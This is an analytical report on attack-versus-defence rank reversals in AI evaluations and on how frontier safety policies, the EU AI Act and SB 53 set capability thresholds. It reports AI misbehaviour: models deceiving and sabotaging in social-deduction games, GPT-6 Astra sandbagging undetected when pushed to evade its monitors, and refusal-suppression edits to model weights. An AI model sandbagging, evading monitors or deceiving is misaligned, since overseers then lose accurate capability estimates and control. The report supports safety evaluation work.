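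The role itself seems to cause some of this. In a separate experiment, six models wrote speeches for the same moments in a game, once as a villager and once as a wolf with instructions to talk like a villager. The wolf speeches contained more words from the researchers' list of certainty words, but only about one more per 600 words.

A player's role also shapes their speech enough for simple text classifiers to detect it. One classifier distinguished wolves from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy. Another distinguished ordinary villagers from special roles that also want the village to win, with 89.8% accuracy. Such a classifier can evidently succeed by recognising a player's duties without recognising deception.

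These results show that the jobs differ, but a model could still be good at both. Cui and colleagues did not rank the models by role or check which statements were false. An exception such as Claude Sonnet 4, which deceived well in Mini-Mafia but detected poorly, is better evidence for separate abilities, though one model among ten could be a quirk.

Detection may not be a single ability. When five models tried to identify a speaker's side from one speech, their accuracy ranged from 60.8% to 70.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-oss was the least accurate of the five on ordinary wolves and villagers, but the most accurate on an earlier set of speeches that included the special roles. The two sets also differed in other ways, so this only hints that the best detector depends on who is speaking.

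### Ability and willingness

A model may do badly as an attacker because it declines to attack. Its score then combines two things:

score = share of tasks attempted × success rate when it tries

If unwillingness causes a reversal, the reversal should disappear when the evaluator counts only real attempts. This happens in cybersecurity, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% as an attacker in the July 2026 tests but solved every puzzle it did not refuse.

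*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) measured the two parts separately for deception. Five models play three missions together, and before each mission every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator or a defector. Defectors learn everyone's role and try to sabotage the mission without being caught, while cooperators try to complete it and accuse the defectors. The game is set in ten different stories, including hospital triage and insurance claims, with the same rules in each. The researchers ran over 1,000 games with 12 models, all from 2025 or earlier.

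Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to cooperate 95% of the time, but it was the best defector, winning nearly half the time when it took that role. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated only 20% of the time. An evaluator who counted successful sabotage across all missions would rate Gemini as several times more dangerous than Claude, even though Gemini was the less skilled saboteur. Claude would score about 2% (5% of missions times nearly half), while Gemini would score about 16% (80% of missions times 20%) even if it had the lowest success rate in the study, roughly 20%.

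Whether that ranking is wrong depends on what a company wants to know. It needs the combined score to estimate how often a model will deceive people in normal use, and the success rate to estimate what the model could do after someone removes its reluctance.

The study also contains an apparent reversal in skill, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate accuser and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the best defector. There are two reasons for doubt:

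- **Few defections:** If Claude played the minimum of 900 missions, it defected in only about 45, which gives its success rate a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. More than 90% of those defections came from two of the ten stories, a fantasy quest and a criminal gang.
- **Easier accusations:** A correct accusation earns 4 points when one of the other four players is a defector, but only 2 points when two are. Gemini defected most often and never played against itself, so on average it faced fewer defectors than any other model did.

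Overall, Olson and colleagues found that better accusers also tended to be better defectors.

The researchers also edited the open models' weights to suppress refusals. The edited Gemma and DeepSeek models chose to defect much more often, while the Qwen and Llama models changed less. But the edited models were worse at achieving their goals, so suppressing refusals did not reveal hidden skill at deception. The edits may have damaged the models' general ability, which the researchers could check by testing whether the edited models also became worse accusers.

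Government testers can reduce the effect of refusals more directly by switching off a model's system-level safeguards. UK and US agencies did this with closed American models when they compared them with the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Switching off these safeguards removes the filters around a model, but not necessarily any tendency to refuse that the model learned in training.

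### Training that targets one role

The agencies found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Even so, it failed to run code of its choice in any of 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The strongest comparison models did so in 20 tasks on average.

Gaps in training could explain why Kimi K3 did so badly despite strong general scores. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have learned largely from the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, as a White House adviser alleged. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so those outputs would contain few examples of them. This explanation is speculative, but it shows how a model could fail to learn one role's skills without anyone intending it.

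K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, provides a more direct test. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the developer, Moonshot AI, had traced the model's growing attack skill to security content mixed into general training data and security tasks used in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both because it planned to release the model's weights, but it kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared this version with one trained on the full data. Each had three attempts at writing working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The full version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reports scores of 33.3% for K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The cut therefore moved Kimi K3.1 Pro from ahead of DeepSeek's model to behind it.

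That change in order may be luck. The four percentages match 19, 17, 7 and 18 out of 21, so the test probably had 21 tasks or a multiple of that. If it had 21, the cut lowered the model's score by only two tasks. A drop from 90.5% to 81% would be within the margin of error on any test with fewer than about 100 tasks.

The full version of K3.1 Pro gained about 57 percentage points over K3, which is too much to be luck, and the released version kept about 48 of those points after the cut. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Most of the gain in attack skill therefore seems to have come from general training, which should also help defence.

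Moonshot's comparison, as Maier and Constantin describe it, covers only exploits, so it does not show how the cut affected defensive skill, meaning finding or fixing flaws. If only attack skill fell, training can separate the roles, but if both fell, the company removed security knowledge that defenders need too. The answer matters for Moonshot's case for open release, which rests partly on the model's value to defenders, such as teams checking old code for flaws.

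Some indirect evidence suggests that defence suffered. K3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general test of coding agents (65.7% to 58.2%), but lower on CWE-bench, where models find and fix security flaws (45.3% to 64.2%). K3.1 Pro's weakness in repairing flaws might come from the missing security data. But it ran in different harnesses on the two tests, and it may have been weak at repair before the data was cut.

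Z.ai, by contrast, deliberately added training data and environments to make GLM-5.3 a better coding agent, and the model was also highly capable of discovering exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It came last of the 11 models on CWE-bench. These results would fit training that helps attack more than defence, but it is impossible to tell without a version trained on less data.

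The claim that reinforcement learning improves deception more than detection has a similar weakness. The claim comes from comparing different models in *Among Us*, where team sizes could produce the same pattern.

### Producing and judging

Deceivers, debaters and exploiters produce something, while detectors and judges evaluate what others produce. If producing and evaluating are separate abilities, models should rank most similarly across roles that use the same one.

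The correlations so far roughly fit the idea that skill carries over better when the two roles involve similar work. Sellers and buyers both make and assess offers, and their scores correlate at 0.83. Exploiting and fixing flaws both involve writing code, and scores on the two correlate at 0.80 within one harness. The correlations are lower for deceiving and detecting deception (0.63 in Mini-Mafia and 0.71 in *Among Us*), and only about 0.3 for finding and exploiting flaws in smart contracts. However, each figure comes from a different set of 5 to 13 models, and the margins of error overlap. The same pattern would appear if the roles differed in some other way, such as how much each side knows.

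Research proposals offer another way to compare producing with judging, although no opponent tries to mislead the judge and a good proposal is not a loss for its evaluator. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built TASTE, a test in which models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers supplied the answers after discussing their disagreements, and the test kept only their strong preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human expert. The margin of error on the 60% is about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5's result was barely distinguishable from chance.

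Poor judging is evidence of a split between the two abilities only if the same models write good proposals. *IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests that models have trouble with that too. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on research available in 2025, and the researchers compared these with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The models often picked up a field's topics and methods but rarely arrived at the specific approaches people later used. Experts who did not know which proposals were AI-written rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in chance of success.

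The two tests measure different things, since one uses experts' preferences and the other uses later publications. Together they suggest that models struggle both to propose good research and to recognise it. They do not show that the best proposers are poor judges, which is what a reversal between the roles would require.

### A harness that suits one role

If the harness causes a reversal, using a different one should change the models' order more in one role than in the other. Raising every model's score equally would not be evidence of this, because the order would stay the same.

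Ahn and colleagues found the necessary uneven effect in *Among Us*. In games where one model played both sides, they changed only the crewmates' memory and planning. The impostors' win rate fell from 60% to 25% with GPT-4.1 mini but rose from 44% to 52% with Qwen3.6-27B. The two changes differ by 43 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 27 points.

The setup a model runs in can favour one role. In the cybersecurity results, moving o3 into Codex CLI helped it far more at fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A length limit might also matter. The Chinese Werewolf platform cuts off speeches at 240 characters, and 22% of speeches reached or nearly reached that limit. If wolves need more words to defend themselves, the limit could hurt them more than it hurts villagers.

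A reversal that depends on the harness can still matter if people use the models in that harness, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a lasting property of the models.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Comparing finished models cannot separate these explanations, because models from different companies may differ in their training, refusals and usual harness all at once. A better experiment would start with several open-weight models, change one thing at a time, and test every version in both roles against the same opponents or software flaws.

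| Explanation | What the experimenter changes | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Different abilities | The tasks and opponents, with no refusals and one harness | The same models reverse again |
| Willingness | Suppress refusals | Reversals disappear as attack scores rise |
| Targeted training | Remove attack material, or an equal amount of unrelated code | Removing attack material lowers attack skill more than defence skill, and removing unrelated code does not |
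| Producing and judging | Have models write exploits and fixes, and also judge other models' exploits and fixes | Rankings differ more between writing and judging than between attack and defence |
| Harness | Run every model in each harness | Rankings change more in one role than in the other |

A model that is good at attacking a network with no active defenders may do worse against a defender that responds. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that the simulated company network used to test Kimi K3's attack skill had no active defenders. Tests of attack skill should include some opponents that respond.

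The experimenter should compare changes in log-odds, because the same loss of skill looks smaller in percentage points near the top of the scale. A fall from 90.5% to 81% and a fall from 50% to 31% are both 0.8 units of log-odds. If attack fell by the first amount and defence by the second, comparing percentage points alone could suggest that defence had fallen twice as far. If the defence score is near 50%, the experimenter would need about 320 tasks in each role to show reliably that attack fell by 0.8 while defence did not fall.

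Moonshot could run part of this experiment now, since it has already trained both versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the cut reduced defence skill as much as it appears to have reduced attack skill, based on the exploit scores, the full version should score about 65% on CWE-bench, compared with 45.3% for the released one. The benchmark's 250 tasks are more than enough to detect a gap of that size.

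## How do frontier safety policies set their capability thresholds?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their cyberattack thresholds on what a model could do as an attacker, regardless of how well it defends. Google DeepMind also has a threshold for manipulating people, but none for detecting manipulation. For AI research, which has no attacker or defender, companies look at how far a model speeds up or automates the work. The EU and California use a simpler measure, training compute, to decide which models their rules cover.

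In a frontier safety policy, a developer of the most capable models names the abilities it considers dangerous and the safeguards it will apply when a model has them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, and Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new one was coming. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still uses the 2025 framework's three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

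### Attack, defence or neither

An absolute threshold describes something a model can do, such as breaking into a well-protected system. A comparative threshold describes how much the model adds to what people could do without it. A general measure describes overall progress in AI instead of performance on a particular task.

The companies revise their policies often, so the table gives the version that each threshold comes from. Later versions may word it differently.

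| Company and level | Version | Threshold, in brief | Role | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyberattack** | | | | |
| OpenAI, High | 2 | Removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Attack | Absolute and comparative |
| OpenAI, Critical | 2 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal | Attack | Absolute |
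| Google DeepMind | 3.0 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Attack | Comparative |
| Anthropic | 2.2 | No formal threshold, but an area to investigate | Both | None |
| **Manipulation** | | | | |
| OpenAI | 2 | Not a tracked category | None | None |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0 | Can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding severe expected harm | Attack | Absolute and comparative |
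| Anthropic | 2.2 | No threshold | None | None |
| **AI research** | | | | |
| OpenAI, High | 2 | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, relative to 2024 | Neither | Comparative |
| OpenAI, Critical | 2 | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Neither | Absolute or general |
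| Google DeepMind, acceleration | 3.0 | AI progress speeds up substantially compared with historical rates | Neither | General |
| Google DeepMind, automation | 3.0 | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Neither | Absolute |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | Doubles the rate of AI progress relative to 2018–2024 | Neither | General |

A model can meet an absolute threshold but not a comparative one. Suppose freely available tools already let criminals break into a certain kind of system. A new model with the same ability would meet an absolute threshold for it, but might add too little harm to meet a comparative one. A comparative threshold therefore becomes harder to meet as the available tools improve, even if its wording stays the same.

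The cyberattack entry in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which applied until February 2026, is the only one that covers both attackers and defenders. Anthropic planned to consult experts on how models could increase or reduce cyber threats, but did not specify what level of either ability would require stronger safeguards.

OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework, from 2023, but dropped it in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI now counts a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a manipulation threshold in September 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) describes the concern as models that could change beliefs and behaviour at scale. Such a threshold applies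 to a model's ability to persuade, so its resistance to persuasion would not affect whether it reaches the threshold.

### What it means to double AI progress

Anthropic's threshold for AI research originally referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant progress in AI capabilities as a whole.

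The difference can be large because research also needs computing power. As a simple illustration, suppose that the rate of progress is proportional to

√(research labour × computing power)

If AI makes each researcher twice as productive and computing power stays the same, progress speeds up by only 41%. Researchers would have to become four times as productive to double the pace of progress. OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold speed-up, so under the same assumption they would have to become 25 times as productive.

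### What counts as reaching a threshold

All of these thresholds depend on more than a score on one test. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" on some tests and combines the results with expert judgement. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly describes using early-warning tests as part of a broader assessment of a model's capabilities and whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes this change but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

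In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold its policy set at the time for fully automating entry-level AI research. But it acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

In an amended securities filing in November 2026, however, Anthropic said it had met the newer threshold, which applies if a doubling of progress is either observed or expected. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

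A model could also hide its ability by deliberately doing badly on tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when researchers pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI treats the results of all its capability tests as lower bounds, because better prompts, tools or training might reveal more ability.

OpenAI's three categories have no separate threshold for this kind of deception. Anthropic covers it as part of the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. The report also covers evaluations of the automated monitoring meant to catch covert behavior, so it addresses both hiding and detection.

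### What happens when a model reaches one

At OpenAI, a model's capability level determines when safeguards must be in place. OpenAI defines High capability as that which could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025), and requires sufficient safeguards before release. Critical capability could open up new pathways to such harm, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

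Google DeepMind links its critical levels to stronger security for the model's weights (the numbers that would let a thief run it) and to safeguards that the company must judge adequate before release. It says it also applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had the strictest consequence. It committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, from February 2026, rewrote the policy around published safety goals and regular reports on the risk from all deployed models. Anthropic has since clarified that it can still pause when the policy does not require it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's board, can request an outside review of the risk reports.

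Competitors' actions can also affect these consequences. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic's policy has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### Thresholds based on training compute

GovAI describes company safety policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. But a law that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would require someone to test every model first, so legislators in the EU and California instead used the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, a proxy that developers can calculate before training begins.

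For a standard language model, a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model in the example exceeds this threshold, so its provider would have to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model that used less compute as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation.

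SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, so it would not cover the same model. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a transparency report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. From 2027, a state agency must review the law's definitions every year and recommend updates.

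Under both SB 53 and the EU's rules, the amount of compute, which is not specific to attack or defence, brings a developer under the rules. The developer then sets capability thresholds that mostly concern attack. SB 53 requires large developers to explain the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, names "cyber offence" and "harmful manipulation" among the risks that its signatories must assess.

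### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical capability in Astra. By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that the model met the threshold. It released Astra two days later.

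The automated tests mostly put Astra in the attacker's role. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, and scores how far it gets towards running code of its choice. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected some of the flaws were in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one from memory instead.

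OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded much more often than Sol. It also found and used two zero-days, flaws that the software's maintainers don't yet know about. The published results are for Astra with the looser safeguards available to approved defenders, because the default ones would have blocked much of the work.

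Four other tests show how far Astra had moved ahead of Sol. The security company Irregular ran the last two.

| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how compiled programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software similar to parts of OpenAI's own systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
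| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks, with at least one success | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

None of these results was enough by itself, because the Critical threshold concerns what a model can do against hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI's experts tested this more directly by asking Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra could use up to 64 copies of itself as assistants.

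Astra took 29 hours to break out of the browser's protections and run commands on the computer. The experts then realised that this build lacked some of the defences in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and turned an ordinary user account into one with full control within 12 hours.

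OpenAI summarised its finding as the ability to discover and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. This closely matches the first of the two conditions for Critical capability, either of which is sufficient. The condition sets an absolute level, so it does not depend on how Astra ranks against Sol or any other model.

Some of the evidence pointed the other way. Irregular saw successful attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but none on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. Irregular and OpenAI may have chosen different targets, allowed different amounts of time or computing power, or meant different things by "hardened". The threshold also doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". The classification was therefore a judgement based on several kinds of evidence,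 with no numerical cut-off.

### Numerical cut-offs and refusals

OpenAI did use numerical cut-offs for biology, where it placed Astra at the High level. It ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge and based each cut-off on how well human experts performed.

| Test | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
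| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI uses the column that counts refusals as successes, which puts Astra above the cut-off on three tests instead of two. This keeps a cautious model from appearing less capable than it is, but the resulting scores are upper bounds because Astra might have answered some of the refused questions wrongly. For the more dangerous Critical level, OpenAI also tested a version of Astra trained not to refuse. Astra stayed below the cut-off on all four of those tests.

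Astra did not reach the High level in AI self-improvement. It scored 78%, below the cut-off, on a test built from 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments. The test includes six tasks in which a model has to rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments without knowing what to look for. A model that is better at auditing other models would therefore move slightly closer to a threshold for dangerous capability.

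### Where defensive ability came in

Defensive skill did not count for or against Astra in the cybersecurity classification. Defenders can also use the skills of finding flaws and analysing compiled programs, but the threshold concerns what an attacker could do with them. The experts asked Astra for vulnerability reports and patches only after their evaluations had finished, and OpenAI reports no score for the patches.

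The classification affected what defenders could do with the model. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections, which included encrypting copies of the model, monitoring its reasoning and actions, and training it to refuse more harmful requests. Constantin reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interfere with legitimate security work more than it ultimately wanted.

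To reduce that problem, OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced security abilities first. It planned to extend access to other approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. With Daybreak Blue, Astra completed 92% of requests to write an exploit as proof that a flaw was real, up from 2.4% with the default safeguards. Its completion rate for simulated attacks, which organisations use to test their own defences, rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

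Under Daybreak Blue, Astra and Sol both completed 100% of the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws. OpenAI ran these tests to check that its safeguards allow useful defensive work, so they can't show which model is the better defender. Even for approved users, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cybersecurity tasks, many of which the programme isn't meant to allow.

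## Can a single threshold work when roles rank models differently?

A single threshold can work if it applies to the ability that causes the harm. A limit on attack skill does not depend on how well a model defends, so a reversal in rank does not affect it. Reversals do make a limit less reliable if it is set on the average of the two roles, or on a stand-in for attack such as defence skill or general ability. Decisions that depend on defence, such as whether to trust a model to review another model's work, need a separate limit.

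### Rank and level

A ranking compares models with each other, while a threshold compares each model with a fixed level. Suppose model X scores 70 out of 100 in attack and 40 in defence, and model Y scores 55 and 80, so X ranks first in attack and Y in defence. If the threshold for attack is 50, both models exceed it. If it is 60, only X does, and if it is 75, neither does. In all three cases the result depends only on the attack scores, so the reversed ranking in defence has no effect.

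The outcome changes when the limit applies to something else:

| Rule | X (attack 70, defence 40) | Y (attack 55, defence 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Average above 60 | Missed (55) | Caught (67.5) |
| Attack above 60 | Caught | Missed |
| Either role above 60 | Caught | Caught |

If attack is the danger, the limit on the average misclassifies both models. It also gives developers an incentive to neglect a dangerous model's defensive skills, since doing so could bring it under the limit. X is under the limit only because it defends badly. With a defence score of 55 instead of 40, it would average 62.5 and exceed the limit.

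The limit on either role catches X, but it also catches Y, whose attack score is below 60. Catching Y is a false alarm unless strong defence is itself a reason for safeguards, which it can be because finding flaws also helps attackers.

Even a limit on attack alone has to allow for chance. If Y's score of 55 means that it solved 55 of 100 tasks, the upper 95% confidence bound on its true success rate is 63%, so an evaluator cannot rule out that Y is above 60. Having an 80% chance of ruling that out would take about 600 independent tasks. Ranking two models five points apart takes more, about 1,560 games each, partly because the evaluator has to test for a difference in either direction.

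### The cost of measuring the wrong role

Suppose an evaluator judges models' attack ability from their defence scores alone. Assume that both scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across models, and are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Models with the same defence score then have attack scores that average ρ times that score, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). If ρ is 0.71, as in the Minecraft version of *Among Us*, average defenders have attack scores that average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.70. The upper 95% bound on an average defender's attack score is therefore 1.645 × 0.70, or 1.16 standard deviations above the average for all models. A model at that level would attack better than 88% of models.

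The correlation is uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 0.23, where the bound is 1.60, to 0.91, where the bound is 0.68. Assuming normality may also be too optimistic, because a developer can deliberately train or suppress one role's skills, which could make extreme specialists more common than a normal distribution implies.

Suppose the models that need safeguards are those at least one standard deviation above average in attack, or 16% of all models. The table below uses the same correlation of 0.71 and assumes perfect measurement. In the last two rows, the cut-off is lowered until the rule catches 95% of these strong attackers.

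| Limit applies to | Cut-off, in standard deviations | Strong attackers caught | All models caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1.00 | 100% | 16% |
| Higher of the two scores | 1.00 | 100% | 23% |
| Average of the two scores | 1.00 | 71% | 14% |
| Defence | 1.00 | 54% | 16% |
| Average, with a safety margin | 0.53 | 95% | 28% |
| Defence, with a safety margin | −0.17 | 95% | 57% |

Applying the attack cut-off to defence scores misses nearly half of the strong attackers. Adding a safety margin catches most of those, but it lowers the cut-off to below the average model's score, and almost three-quarters of the models flagged are then false alarms. The average of the attack and defence scores works better than defence alone because it includes the attack score, but with a margin, nearly half of the models it flags are still false alarms.

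### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In late 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about whether one general measure could set limits for the whole industry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns from a very large body of text. If the model gives probability p to each token that actually comes next, then

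loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model at 0.76, and the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

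Loss has some advantages over a set of tests. It sums up broad ability in one number, and developers can measure it before the later stages of training. It also keeps falling after ordinary tests stop being useful. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, reached that point. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, but about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. A limit based on such a test would have to be replaced regularly.

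In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, made the broader case for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes's short commentary of the same title (2026) quotes the essay's two principles, that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each one. Downes objects that this amounts to no limits. The objection has some force, since an evolving limit restrains a developer only if someone can refuse to raise it. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that the essay names no outside verifier.

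The proposal does include a condition on the defending side. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The proposal therefore combines a general measure of what models can do with a separate measure of how well people can oversee them.

### Anthropic's reply

On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published the company's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). But he argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit.

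The first drawback is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one scale. The figures for four OpenAI models come from a Chinese account of the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
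|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. The limit on the average failed in the same way with X and Y. A loss limit also could not have separated Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which all had a loss of 0.279 while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

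The second drawback is that developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how training winds down or adding a second training objective. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. Lowering a score on finished models is harder, because the developer has to make a worse product or misreport the results.

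Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in one can reward bad behaviour. In support, Kaplan reported misalignment scores for four models that went through later training together, where lower is better:

- Claude Haiku 5.5: 3.19
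- Claude Sonnet 5.5: 3.10
- Claude Opus 5.5: 2.79
- Claude Fable 5.2: 2.67

The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, though Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Four unrelated scores would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour.

There is also a case for limiting pretraining in particular, because a model with stronger pretraining can do more tasks without writing out its reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan replies that monitoring models improve with pretraining too. In the attack–defence model, hiding and detecting then both get better, so the result depends on which improves faster and on which model does the monitoring. If a company uses a cheaper, older model to watch its newest one, the newest model's gains in detection don't help.

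Losses are also hard to compare between companies because they depend on the data and on how a model divides text into tokens, as thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 190, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.95. Anthropic reports 0.313 for Claude 1, from 2023, while OpenAI reports 0.732 for an unreleased model from November 2026. Claude 1 is obviously not the stronger model; its loss is lower because the two companies tested on different code.

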